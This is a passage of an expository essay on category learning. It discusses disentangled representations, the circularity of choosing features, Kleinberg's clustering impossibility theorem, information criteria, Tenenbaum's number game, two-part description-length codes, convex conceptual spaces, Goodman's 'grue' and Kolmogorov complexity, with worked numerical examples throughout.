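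Anyone with enough ordinary features to tell the birds apart can define all of these properties using "and", "or" and "not", even though the properties may look artificial. If Thingspace had one yes-or-no dimension for each of them, all things would be equally far apart, so there would be no clusters. We can avoid this by giving some properties more weight, perhaps those with the shortest definitions. But the length of a definition depends on the vocabulary we start with, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" illustrates.

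Unlabelled data alone are generally not enough to identify which features are basic. Suppose pictures of a ball vary only in the ball's size and brightness. A learner might try to recover these two *factors of variation* from unlabelled pictures, with one coordinate for each. Researchers call the result a *disentangled representation*. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible in general without inductive biases about both the model and the data.

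To see why, suppose size and brightness are independent and follow the same bell curve. If we plot one against the other, the pictures form a round cloud. If we then turn the axes by 45 degrees, one new coordinate is proportional to the sum of size and brightness, and the other to their difference. These coordinates are also independent, follow the same bell curve and determine each picture just as well, so the pictures give no reason to prefer either pair. If the factors have other distributions, we can rescale each to a bell curve, turn the axes and undo the rescaling. Francesco Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), states that a representation that separates the factors in one description must therefore mix them in the other, where changing any one factor changes every coordinate.

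Experiments with existing methods supported the same conclusion. Locatello and colleagues apparently could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, and better disentanglement did not seem to reduce the number of examples needed for later tasks. A longer version of the work, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always identify the same representations as disentangled.

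### The circularity objection

If neither the density nor the unlabelled data can determine the features, the learner must choose them in some other way. To find that dogs form a dense region, we might measure fur, bark and DNA. But we could measure endless other properties, and we seem to pick these because we already know that dogs are alike in them. If so, the choice of features depends on the category they are supposed to help us find.

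Yudkowsky makes a similar objection to the second statement, calling it "a bit chicken-and-eggish". He argues that the probability distribution comes from drawing boundaries, not the other way around. A learner who already had the whole distribution could make every inference from it and would have no use for boundaries. That last claim is too strong, because such a learner might still want short words for communication or a summary that fits in limited memory. But real learners have to estimate the distribution by pooling cases, which requires already treating some of them as alike.

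Some circularity of this kind is harmless. In k-means, the groups and the centres depend on each other, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two. With the points 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 11 and 12 and initial centres at 1 and 4, the centres move to 1.5 and 8, then to 2.5 and 11, where they stay. A different start can lead to a different answer, but there are usually only a few. The method can't resolve the circularity in choosing features this way, because none of its steps revises the list of features.

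Evolution may have supplied the features. An animal's senses respond to only a few kinds of signal, and natural selection shaped their sensitivity according to how it affected survival and reproduction, which requires no categories in advance. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* compares colours by their amounts of red, green and blue, which puts blue 4.2 units from blue-green and 7.1 from red. Three numbers are enough because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor.

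This gives a learner a starting point, but the resulting clusters may be specific to one set of senses. Cameras also have their own scales. Le Lan and Dinh note that manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to perform well on the "Shirley card", a reference photograph for checking colour.

Another reply is that the choice of features matters little, because dogs form much the same group whether we go by DNA, face or bark. Suppose ten yes-or-no features each match membership of a group 90% of the time, with independent errors. One learner sorts things by majority vote among five of the features, and another does the same with the other five. Each is right about 99% of the time, and they agree on about 98% of things. Rescaling individual features does not weaken this kind of agreement, because it does not change the statistical dependence between them.

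Such agreement is evidence of a real group because it could have failed to appear. It does fail for Yudkowsky's "wiggins", whose green eyes and black hair predict nothing else about them. But the reply works only for features that someone already considers relevant. Over all possible properties, the ugly duckling theorem applies and no group stands out. So the learner still needs a suitable pool of features, though not exactly the right ones. (Work on natural latents, which a later section covers, makes this kind of agreement part of a formal test.)

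### Learning the dimensions from the categories

In *REFRESH*, Sanborn, Heller and colleagues (2021) try to explain where some of the features come from. Psychologists call two dimensions *separable* if people can easily attend to one and ignore the other, as with size and colour, and *integral* if people can't easily do this, as with hue and saturation. Most models of categorisation assume a set of separable dimensions.

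The REFRESH model starts with a space that has no preferred directions. It represents each category by one or more bell-shaped clusters, which can be long and thin in any direction. It also learns which cluster shapes are common across categories. Bowls, for example, have similar shapes but many colours, whereas gold objects have similar colours but many shapes. After learning enough categories like these, the model assigns a higher probability to new categories whose members have either similar colours or similar shapes.

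To check whether real categories have this structure, Sanborn and colleagues used internet photographs in which two people had outlined and named the main object. They kept 7,955 photographs in 107 categories whose names children learn early. For each object they measured three aspects of colour (lightness, strength of colour and hue) and seven aspects of shape, and standardised all ten measurements. Categories that varied widely in one aspect of colour tended to vary widely in the others, but how much a category varied in colour was almost unrelated to how much it varied in shape.

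They then trained the model on two colour dimensions, two shape dimensions and the category names. To describe the similarities it had learned, they fitted the exponent r in a standard distance formula, which for two equally weighted dimensions is

d = (|x₁ − y₁|^r + |x₂ − y₂|^r)^(1/r).

With r = 2, this is the straight-line distance, which stays the same if we rotate the axes. With r = 1, it is the distance along a grid of streets parallel to the axes, so it can change if we rotate them. Two points that differ by 3 in one dimension and 4 in the other are 5 apart in a straight line and 7 apart along the streets.

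The best-fitting exponent was close to 2 for two colour dimensions or two shape dimensions, and close to 1 for one of each. The model had learned to separate colour from shape, although its starting assumptions did not favour any direction. In a further test with artificial categories, Sanborn and colleagues rotated the training clusters by 45 degrees, and the learned axes rotated with them.

Training can also change which dimensions people separate. In one experiment that Sanborn and colleagues simulate, people classified faces that varied along arbitrary blends of photographs. Variation in an irrelevant blend reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points in untrained people, but by only 0.2 points in people with earlier training on the relevant blend. People are unlikely to have evolved to separate these particular blends, though Sanborn and colleagues accept that dimensions such as size and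 colour may be innate.

REFRESH answers only part of the circularity objection. Sanborn and colleagues chose the ten measurements and their scales. Rotating the axes makes no difference to the model, but stretching them unevenly would change the shapes of the clusters and could change what the model learns. For most of their simulations of human experiments, they also set the cluster shapes by hand. They got the idea for these shapes from the photographs, but chose them to match human behaviour.

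The model also needs the category names. Sanborn and colleagues argue that a method that uses only the variation among the pictures would not find the dimensions people use, because those dimensions also depend on how people group things. This fits Locatello and colleagues' result, because the names supply information that unlabelled pictures lack. A child can get the same information from adults who already have the categories, but that doesn't explain how people formed the categories before they had words for them.

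## Choosing how many categories to make

Even when the features and scales are settled and the learner knows the density exactly, the cluster tree doesn't show which level to stop at. A fox terrier may lie in a dense region of terriers, inside a wider region of dogs, inside a still wider region of animals. All three regions are density clusters, so the tree includes them all. Arias-Castro and Coda, whose conditions lead to Hartigan's tree, deliberately leave aside the question of how many groups there are.

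We could give every peak its own category, as mean shift does. This determines the number of categories, but it always gives the finest ones, however shallow the valleys between peaks. If wire-haired and smooth-haired terriers had slightly separate peaks, a learner using this rule would have a category for each but none for dogs.

The points 0, 1, 4, 5, 20, 21, 24 and 25 show the same problem on a small scale. They form four pairs and also two groups of four.

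### Kleinberg's theorem

The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002), considers any method that takes the distances between things and returns a single *partition*, a division into groups that don't overlap. He proposes three conditions:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible partition, some set of distances makes the method return it.
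- *Consistency*: if distances within the groups shrink or stay the same, and distances between groups grow or stay the same, the partition stays the same.

Kleinberg proves that no method satisfies all three conditions. Single linkage, which joins the closest points first, can satisfy any two of them with a suitable rule for when to stop.

| When to stop joining | Groups in the example | Condition that fails |
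|---|---|---|
| When four groups remain | four pairs | Richness: the method never returns three groups |
| When the next gap is longer than 2 | four pairs | Scale invariance: halving every distance gives two groups |
| When the next gap is longer than a tenth of the largest distance | four pairs | Consistency: moving the four right-hand points 15 further away gives two groups |

To see why all three conditions conflict, suppose a method satisfies scale invariance and consistency and can return both the four pairs and the two groups of four. By consistency, it must return the four pairs whenever the distances within pairs are small enough and all other distances are large enough. Say that "small enough" means at most 1 and "large enough" means at least 10, and that the same limits work for the two groups of four. (Other limits would only change the numbers below.)

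If the distance is 0.01 within each pair, 1 between pairs in the same group of four, and 10 between the groups of four, the method must return the two groups. Multiplying every distance by 10 gives 0.1, 10 and 100, and the method must then return the four pairs. But scale invariance requires the same answer both times. So the method can't return both a partition and a finer version of it, whereas richness requires it to be able to return every partition.

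The proof uses data with groups at two scales, just as terriers are a category within dogs. A method can choose between the scales by using a fixed length or a preset number of groups, but either choice violates one of the conditions.

### The dispute over consistency

Most critics of the theorem reject consistency. Suppose a method divides the eight points into two groups of four, and we then move the points to 0.9, 1, 4, 4.1, 25.9, 26, 29 and 29.1. This doesn't increase any distance within a group or reduce any distance between the groups, so consistency requires the same two groups. But the points now form four pairs, with the members of each pair 0.1 apart and the nearest other pair about 3 away, so four groups look at least as natural as two.

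Strazzeri and Sánchez-García (2018), in *Morse Theory and an Impossibility Theorem for Graph Clustering*, point out that such changes can make the structure inside a group as pronounced as we like. Their weaker version of consistency requires, among other things, that longer distances within groups shrink by at least as much as shorter ones. This requirement rules out the move above, and they prove that the weaker version is compatible with the other two conditions.

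Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018), in *Clustering Redemption*, instead require the partition to stay the same only if the best number of groups does. They find that number by the "elbow method", which picks the number of groups at which adding the last group divides the clustering error by the largest factor. If we measure error by the total squared distance that k-means minimizes, going from one group to two in the original example divides it by about 25, and going from three to four divides it by 9, so the method gives two. After the move, the factors are about 66 and 480, so it gives four. Cohen-Addad and colleagues show that single linkage satisfies their revised conditions if it uses this method to set the number of groups.

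Ackerman and Ben-David argue in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008) that the sound idea behind consistency is that such a change shouldn't make the original partition worse. Another partition may still improve more and overtake it. One of their measures compares each point's distance to its own group's representative with its distance to the next nearest representative, so lower scores are better. When we move the eight points, the score for two groups improves from 0.13 to 0.08, but the score for four groups improves from 0.25 to 0.03. They also prove that a quality measure can satisfy suitably restated versions of all three conditions.

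In the comments on the blog post *why i dont buy clustering axioms* (2009), one reader defends consistency, arguing that it is meant to stop a method from overturning its own earlier answers and is fairly uncontroversial when the number of groups is fixed. That defence is reasonable for a fixed number, but it doesn't help a learner who has to choose the number. Another reader asks whether richness conflicts with the need for an inductive bias. It doesn't, because a method can strongly favour some partitions and still be able to return any of them.

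### Keeping the whole hierarchy

A learner who keeps a whole tree of groups can add the four pairs without giving up the two groups of four. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) restate the conditions for methods that return such a tree. Richness now means that, for every partition, some set of distances produces a tree that contains all of that partition's groups. Consistency means that if the tree contains all the groups of a partition, it still contains them when distances within those groups shrink and distances between them grow, although new groups may appear. Kuroda and colleagues keep scale invariance and add that the tree must not depend on the names of the things.

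They prove that these conditions are compatible and that uncountably many methods satisfy them. Single linkage is one, if it merges tied groups at the same time. Another family of methods counts a set as a group if its largest internal distance is less than a chosen fraction of the smallest distance from a member to an outsider. In the original eight points, the ratio of these distances is 1/3 for each pair (1 to 3) and for each group of four (5 to 15). Fractions of 1/2 and 1/4 both give methods that satisfy the conditions, but the tree includes all six groups with 1/2 and only the full set and the single points with 1/4.

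Some of the permitted methods are incompatible. On some data, a group from one method partly overlaps a group from another, so no tree can contain both groups. Kuroda and colleagues find an uncountable family of methods, any two of which conflict in this way.

Every method must include each group that is separated well enough from everything else, but how much separation is enough depends on the method. For any finite collection of methods, some amount of separation is enough for all of them, but no amount is enough for all methods. The only groups in every permitted tree are therefore the full set and the single points.

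A further requirement removes some of this freedom. Some sets of distances, called *ultrametrics*, already encode a tree, and we can require a method to return that tree when given those distances. Kuroda and colleagues prove that every method that also meets this requirement includes every group whose largest internal distance is less than its smallest distance to an outsider. All such methods therefore find the four pairs and the two groups of four in our example, though they can still disagree about less distinct groups.

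So a learner can have the categories "animal", "dog" and "terrier" at once without contradiction, as English speakers do. The problem returns when someone needs a single partition, for example to give each photograph exactly one label. Any rule for cutting the tree into a partition is the kind of method Kleinberg considered, so it must violate one of the original three conditions.

### Charging for extra categories

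A learner can use a penalty for complexity to choose the number of categories. A *Gaussian mixture* is a density made by adding bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and width. If each curve, or *component*, represents a category, choosing the number of components also sets the number of categories.

A learner looking for the mixture with the highest likelihood, which here is the product of the densities at the observed points, won't find one, because the likelihood can grow without limit. Suppose one narrow curve is centred on a single observation and a broad curve covers the rest. The height of a bell curve is about 0.4 divided by its width (its standard deviation), so making the narrow curve ten times narrower makes the density at that observation about ten times as high. The broad curve keeps the density at every other observation above some positive value, so the likelihood keeps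 growing as the narrow curve shrinks.

*Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* shows that this is possible with any data set. The resulting categories are gerrymandered, like the tiny circles around the sixteen measured lemons. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016) warns that mixtures with some very small widths and weights can have a high likelihood but little practical use.

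*Component-weighted sparse group LASSO for finite mixture regression models* (2026) describes two remedies: penalising small widths or giving all components the same width. With either remedy, adding a component still can't worsen the best achievable fit and nearly always improves it slightly, so likelihood alone favours too many categories.

The *Bayesian information criterion*, which the statistician Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, charges for each adjustable number, or parameter, in the model. One way to write the score is

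ln L − (p/2) ln n,

where L is the highest likelihood that the model reaches, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. The model with the highest score wins. With one feature, an extra component adds three parameters: a weight, a centre and a width. For 200 observations, the charge is 1.5 × ln 200, or about 7.9, so the extra component must multiply the likelihood by about 2,800 to be worth adding. A simplicity prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would set the same standard if the component took 11.5 bits to describe. The charge is finite, so it can't offset an unlimited likelihood, and the learner still needs a limit on narrow widths.

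Suppose the things come from two equally common kinds, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the approximate average gain in log-likelihood from using two components instead of one.

| Distance between the centres | Peaks in the density | Gain with 200 observations (charge 7.9) | Gain with 2,000 observations (charge 11.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | two | 92 | 920 |
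| 2 | one | 2 | 20 |

When the centres are 6 apart, the criterion chooses two categories for either sample size. When they are 2 apart, it typically chooses one category for 200 observations and two for 2,000, much as someone might begin to tell breeds apart after seeing enough dogs. The density has only one peak in that case, so neither mean shift nor Hartigan's tree would separate the two kinds even with unlimited data. (Psychological models by Anderson and by Emmanuel Pothos and Nick Chater use related trade-offs to set the number of groups, as a later section explains.)

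### Better estimation or an added bias

There is a good case that the penalty is part of estimating density well. A mixture with a spike on each observation fits the sample but estimates the density very poorly. DBSCAN and mean shift avoid the same mistake by smoothing the sample. The penalty per observation for an extra component also approaches zero as the sample grows, falling from about 0.04 with 200 observations to 0.006 with 2,000. On this view, Yudkowsky's first statement already requires some simplicity from anyone with limited data, and adding the word "simple" only makes that explicit.

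This argument works for estimating the density but not for counting categories. The criterion penalizes the number of bell curves because the modeler chose to build the density from them. Arias-Castro and Coda object that a density with another shape may need very many bell curves, which makes the number of groups artificially large.

For example, a learner who builds densities from flat blocks can describe the 1.6/0.4 density exactly with three blocks. A learner who uses bell curves can never match the sharp edges exactly, so the number of curves the criterion selects will keep growing with the sample. Both learners' estimates approach the same density, but neither learner settles on two components, the number of separate clusters in Hartigan's tree. The number of categories therefore depends partly on which shapes the learner treats as simple, an inductive bias that the density doesn't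 supply.

With enough data, the criterion also favors adding a component for any distinction that improves the fit, however slightly, so it gives no lasting reason to stop at "dog". If a learner can tell terriers from other dogs but still treats all dogs as one kind, there must be another reason, such as a limit on how many categories it can remember. Unlike the penalty per observation, that limit doesn't weaken as the sample grows.

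## Drawing a simple boundary

Once a learner has chosen its features and a rough number of categories, it must still decide which cases each category includes. Density alone favours boundaries as tight as the tiny circles around the sixteen lemons. A simplicity prior penalises such boundaries, and in small examples we can calculate the size of the penalty.

### The number game

The *number game* comes from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999). A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. The player sees a few numbers chosen at random from those the program accepts, then judges which others it would accept.

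Suppose the numbers are 2, 8, 16 and 64. If a hypothesis h includes |h| numbers and each is equally likely to come up, the likelihood of n examples is

(1/|h|)ⁿ,

provided that h includes all of them. Otherwise it is zero. The fraction 1/|h| is a density, since it is the probability that the hypothesis gives to each number inside its boundary. Smaller hypotheses have higher densities, and their advantage multiplies with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*.

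| Hypothesis | Numbers included | Likelihood | Compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | (1/50)⁴ | 1/2,600 |
| Powers of two | 7 | (1/7)⁴ | 1 |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | (1/5)⁴ | 3.8 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | (1/4)⁴ | 9.4 |

The size principle explains why "powers of two" is a better hypothesis than "even numbers" when both fit the examples. But it favours a bare list of those examples even more, and only the prior can reverse this.

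There are 3,921,225 ways to choose four numbers from a hundred, so a learner with no reason to favour one list over another can't give any of them a prior above 1/3,921,225. In one setting of Tenenbaum's model, 33 mathematical properties share half of the prior equally, so "powers of two" gets 1/66. That is about 59,000 times the list's maximum prior, which easily outweighs the list's 9.4-fold advantage in likelihood.

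Enough data can outweigh the list's low prior probability. If 20 random draws, with repeats allowed, produced only those four numbers, the list's advantage in likelihood would grow to (7/4)²⁰, or about 73,000. The learner should then conclude that the program leaves out 1, 4 and 32.

Tenenbaum had eight people play the game. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every test number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 otherwise. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple mathematical rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples and dropped below one half about two or three numbers beyond them. A single model produced both patterns by averaging the predictions of the 33 properties and all runs of consecutive numbers, weighting each hypothesis by its prior times its likelihood. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, compared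 with 47% for a version that used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood.

This looks like strong evidence that people have a simplicity prior, but the weaker version omits both the prior and the averaging. Neither version could have chosen the bare list, because Tenenbaum left arbitrary lists out of the model.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compares more versions of the model, using a larger set of human answers to 255 sets of examples. It measures the mismatch between model and people on a scale from 0 to 1. The full model scores 0.36, and removing the size principle improves this slightly, to 0.33. The mismatch rises to 0.60 when the model commits to a single hypothesis instead of averaging, and removing the prior as well raises it only a little further, to 0.66. People do seem to prefer certain rules, but these scores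 give limited evidence about how strongly.

Language models can favor short rules more than people do. *CogGym* (2026), a collection of psychological experiments for comparing people with AI, includes a trial with the examples 15, 39 and 35. Only two of the 11 people thought 41 was likely to belong, but all ten runs of every language model accepted it because it is odd. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers and the odd-number rule covers 50, so the three examples are 2³, or eight, times as likely under the range. A strong enough prior for "odd" outweighs that difference. The trial is not typical, since the researchers picked it from those on which people and models disagreed most.

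People also depart from Bayes's rule in that the order of the examples affects what they conclude. No prior can explain this, because Bayes's rule gives the same answer in any order. People who see 30, 31 and 33 first tend to settle on "numbers around 30", and they keep that rule when 24, 21, 36 and 39 follow. If 31 comes near the end, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) reproduces this effect with a model whose prior favours rules with short descriptions in English. A language model proposes the rules, and the model of the learner keeps only a limited number of them at a time, so it may drop the right one before the decisive example arrives. Cutting that number from 70 to 20 imitates people who have to memorise other numbers during the task.

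### A code in two parts

In the number game, we had to assign the priors by hand. Description length gives a more systematic way to assign them. For example, a feature space might have two features, each recorded as one of 32 values, so that each thing falls in one of 1,024 cells. A learner has seen 40 things, all in different cells, and wants to record which cells they are in using as few bits as possible.

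Without a category, locating each thing takes 10 bits, since there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. Suppose that all 40 things lie in a rectangle of 64 cells. The learner can state the rectangle's four edges, at 5 bits each, and then needs only 6 bits to locate each thing inside it. The learner could instead draw a boundary around exactly the 40 occupied cells. Locating each thing would then take only 5.3 bits, but there are about 2²⁴⁰ ways to choose 40 cells from 1,024, so the boundary alone would take about 240 bits.

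| Category | Bits for the boundary | Bits for the 40 things | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Rectangle of 64 cells | 20 | 240 | 260 |
| Exactly the observed cells | 240 | 213 | 453 |

A complete code would need another bit or two to show which of the three methods it uses. The gerrymandered category is worse than having no category at all. Some of its loss comes from a wasteful code that ignores the fact that no cell repeats. If the learner uses that fact, the totals fall to 399, 237 and 399, and the gerrymandered category exactly breaks even, because stating its boundary already lists the data.

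This is a *two-part code*. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the general rule, which is to choose the hypothesis H that minimizes L(H) + L(D|H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data using that hypothesis.

We can rewrite the totals to show what density contributes. The things in the rectangle are 16 times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the grid, and log₂ 16 is 4, which is the number of bits the rectangle saves on each thing. In general,

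bits saved = n log₂ r − L(boundary),

where n is the number of things and r is how many times denser they are than an even spread. The rectangle saves 40 × 4 − 20 = 140 bits. The tight boundary has a higher density ratio, 25.6, but its saving of 187 bits on the things doesn't cover the 240 bits for the boundary. Yudkowsky's first statement, about unusually high density, concerns the first term of this sum, and the word "simple" in the second statement adds the other term.

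The balance between the terms shifts as data accumulate. With five things in the rectangle, the bits saved in locating them just equal the bits needed to describe its edges. Suppose one corner of the rectangle is empty, so an L-shape of 48 cells would also hold everything. The L-shape consists of two rectangles, so its boundary takes 40 bits. With 40 things, the L-shape takes 263 bits in total, slightly more than the rectangle's 260. With 60 things, some of them now sharing cells, the L-shape takes 375 bits and the rectangle takes 380, so the learner should switch to the more complicated shape.

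Adding description lengths is the same as multiplying a prior by a likelihood. *Kraft's inequality* states that in a code where the receiver can tell where each message ends, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most 1. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to turn code lengths into probabilities. The rectangle's 20 bits correspond to a prior of 2⁻²⁰. Each of the 40 things has probability 1/64 inside the rectangle, so the likelihood is (1/64)⁴⁰, or 2⁻²⁴⁰, and the product is 2⁻²⁶⁰. *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* derives the general result by taking negative logarithms of both sides of Bayes's rule. The hypothesis with the shortest total description therefore has the highest probability.

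Conversely, we can turn any prior into a code by giving shorter descriptions to the hypotheses it favours. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* concludes that, mathematically, description length adds nothing to the Bayesian approach. Every prior is therefore a simplicity prior in some code, and the advice to prefer simple boundaries means nothing until we choose a code.

One argument for simple boundaries works for any code that the learner fixes in advance. The grid has 278,784 possible rectangles. If 40 things were scattered at random over the cells, the chance that any rectangle of 64 cells or fewer would hold all of them is less than 1 in 10⁴², but some set of 40 cells is certain to hold them. A good fit by a rectangle is therefore evidence of a real concentration, while a good fit by a set of cells drawn afterwards is not. As with the 109 tennis concepts, the argument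 depends on the number of candidate shapes being small, and any other 278,784 shapes fixed beforehand would do as well.

Yang and colleagues note that the precision of the measurements also affects the balance between the two parts of the code. If each feature had 1,024 values instead of 32, the four edges would take 40 bits instead of 20, but a rectangle covering the same share of the space would still save 4 bits per thing.

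### Convex regions

Psychologists and philosophers often express simplicity as a condition on shape. A region is *convex* if it contains every point between any two of its members, so a disc is convex but a ring is not. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors represents concepts as regions of *conceptual spaces*, feature spaces where nearby points stand for things people judge similar. In his theory, a natural property such as a colour covers a convex region.

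Convex sets can be described more briefly than arbitrary ones. On the grid, an arbitrary set of cells takes up to 1,024 bits to describe, one for each cell. A convex set meets each row in one unbroken run, so listing the first and last column for each row describes it in at most 320 bits.

Categories are automatically convex if the learner has a typical example, or *prototype*, of each one and assigns everything to the nearest prototype by straight-line distance. The points closer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a straight line, and a region bounded only by such lines is convex. With the street-grid distance that suits separable dimensions, the boundaries can bend and the regions may not be convex. Five prototypes at 10 bits each would divide the whole grid among five categories using 50 bits, while assigning every cell freely to one of the five would take about 2,400.

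Density peaks can also produce convex regions. Around a peak shaped like a bell curve, each of Hartigan's density clusters is an interval in one dimension and an ellipse in two, and both are convex. One proposal combines density and convexity by requiring that a natural category stay convex however many of its rarest members we remove. If two peaks have a valley between them, the boundary then has to fall in the valley, because a category containing both peaks would split into two pieces once its rarer members were removed.

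However, convexity doesn't follow from density alone. Houses along a winding river form a single dense cluster that bends, so it isn't convex. Overlapping categories can also have non-convex regions. Suppose two equally common kinds follow bell curves centred on 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. To make the fewest mistakes, a learner should guess the narrow kind between −1.57 and 1.57 and the wide kind on both sides of that range, which splits the wide kind's region in two.

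Convexity can conflict with density in everyday concepts too. If we plot people by age and height, a rectangle that holds all the children also covers an empty corner, where one-year-olds would be 1.4 metres tall. A shape that follows the children's growth would avoid that corner but take longer to describe. Extra words partly solve this, because "infant", "toddler" and "teenager" can each have a small rectangle with little empty space.

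Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that such criteria are about minds, not the world. They accept that principles of mental economy can exclude contrived concepts such as "cat or dog", which are awkward to think with. But the concept of an orc is easy to think with, so it counts as natural by these criteria although no orcs exist. They conclude that what Gärdenfors and his colleagues call "cognitive naturalness" is really *cognitive sparseness*, the property of belonging to a small, economical set of concepts. Gärdenfors replies that evolution has fitted our concepts to reality. Scholz and Vosgerau answer that a useful way of thinking need not be accurate, citing the contrast between our colour concepts and the physical spectrum of light.

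The objection shows that convexity is not a complete account, but the two-part code excludes orcs because a rectangle around an empty part of the grid takes 20 bits to describe and saves none. The density term connects the category to the world, while convexity is a version of the simplicity term. A harder problem is that conceptual spaces usually come from people's judgements of similarity. Scholz and Vosgerau quote Gärdenfors's worry that we could pick a space in which our favourite properties count as natural.

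### Simple in which language?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue" raises the same worry about descriptions. For some future time t, a thing is *grue* if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. *Bleen* swaps the two colours. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have the same likelihood. The two claims differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before t.

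Whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words a speaker starts with. An English speaker has to mention a time to define "grue", but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention one to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Suppose the extra clause adds 30 bits. An English speaker's prior then favours green emeralds over grue ones by a factor of 2³⁰, about a billion, and the other speaker's prior favours grue emeralds by the same factor. Both can follow Bayes's rule perfectly, and no emerald they examine before t will bring their odds any closer together.

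Gärdenfors's answer is geometric. In a space with one dimension for time and others for colour, green covers one connected region, while grue splits in two at t. But if we build the space from grue and bleen instead, green is the region that splits. A better reason to treat green as basic is that an eye can respond to green light without any record of the date, whereas a detector for grue needs a clock. This reason comes from the learner's physical equipment, not from logic.

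A theorem about computer programs seems to limit how much the language can matter. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes this length by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. The constant is roughly the length of an emulator, a program in one language that runs programs from the other.

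*In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that psychologists have overstated the importance of this theorem, because it doesn't guarantee that different languages will rank programs in the same order of complexity. Suppose one language has commands for both addition and multiplication, and another has only addition. A program that multiplies two numbers is as long as one that adds them in the first language, but longer in the second, where it must build multiplication out of addition.

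The constant can also be large compared with the differences that matter. The rectangle on the grid took 20 bits and the gerrymandered set took 240. An emulator might easily take 1,000 bits, so the theorem allows another language to reverse their order. More data would eventually correct a learner with such a language, but at 4 bits per thing, the learner would need 250 things to overcome a 1,000-bit handicap, while people often generalize from three or four.

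Chater and Vitányi (2003), in *The generalized universal law of generalization*, use shortest programs more ambitiously, to measure similarity without choosing any features. They define the distance between two things as the length of the shortest program that turns a representation of one into a representation of the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but very close on this measure, because a short instruction to swap black and white turns one into the other. No program can compute this distance in every case. Chater and Vitányi defend it as an idealisation, like the simplified models of physics and economics, and argue that the cases people encounter are usually regular enough for approximations to work. Their example is Jacob Feldman's experiments on learning logical rules, which a later section covers.

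In *Cognitive Thermometers*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) reply that the theorem only moves the arbitrary choice elsewhere. Before we can look for the shortest program, we must write each thing as a string of symbols, and how we do this can change which things count as simpler. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also use a small example to show how much the vocabulary matters. Four yes-or-no features allow 65,536 possible categories. A logical language with nine operators can define any of them in at most eight symbols, but one with only "or" and "not" needs as many as 35 for some.

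We might hope to discover people's mental language by observing which categories they find easy. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik describe simulations in which researchers gave artificial learners a known logical language and tried to recover it from how they learned. The researchers succeeded in well under 1% of the simulated experiments.

### Ease of processing

Endress concludes, more radically, that formal simplicity does little to explain what people learn. On this view, people prefer hypotheses that are easy to process, and which ones are easy depends on the machinery their minds happen to have.

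Some of the evidence comes from tasks that are formally simpler than others but harder for people. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice that it contains the same shape twice, although symmetry requires the extra step of reversing the copy. In other cases, the same operation is easy in some domains and hard in others. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with later sickness, or a sound with pain, but have great difficulty associating a taste with pain. Adults can learn the pattern ABB in a series of syllables, as in "du-ba-ba", but fail to learn it when A and B stand for nouns and verbs.

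Endress also derives an odd prediction from description length. If a learner repeatedly hears "dog" and then "pig", the shortest total description uses longer units as the recording gets longer. After one minute the learner should decide that the words are "dogdogdog" and "pigpigpig", and after two minutes that each word has four repetitions.

The size principle has drawn similar criticism. In one of Tenenbaum's experiments, people who saw three Dalmatians with an unfamiliar name took the name to mean "Dalmatian", but a single example led to broader guesses. The size principle predicts this, since three Dalmatians in a row would be an odd coincidence if the word meant "dog". Endress objects that children can't know how many millions of dogs there are, but the calculation needs only the proportion of dogs that are Dalmatians. If it is one in a hundred, three examples favour the narrower meaning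 by a million to one. Endress's better point is that surprise at the lack of variety would lead people to the same answer without any calculation.

These findings describe how people behave and leave open how a learner should reason. They are also compatible with a simplicity prior whose language consists of operations the learner finds easy. Endress accepts that a useful measure of complexity could start from such operations. But the taste experiments show that the language can't consist only of general-purpose operations. It must have a shorter description for "this taste causes sickness" than for "this taste causes pain", probably because sickness usually does come from food. The prior then contains knowledge about the world, so "simple" is no longer a good name for what it favours.

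### Do different learners find the same things easy?

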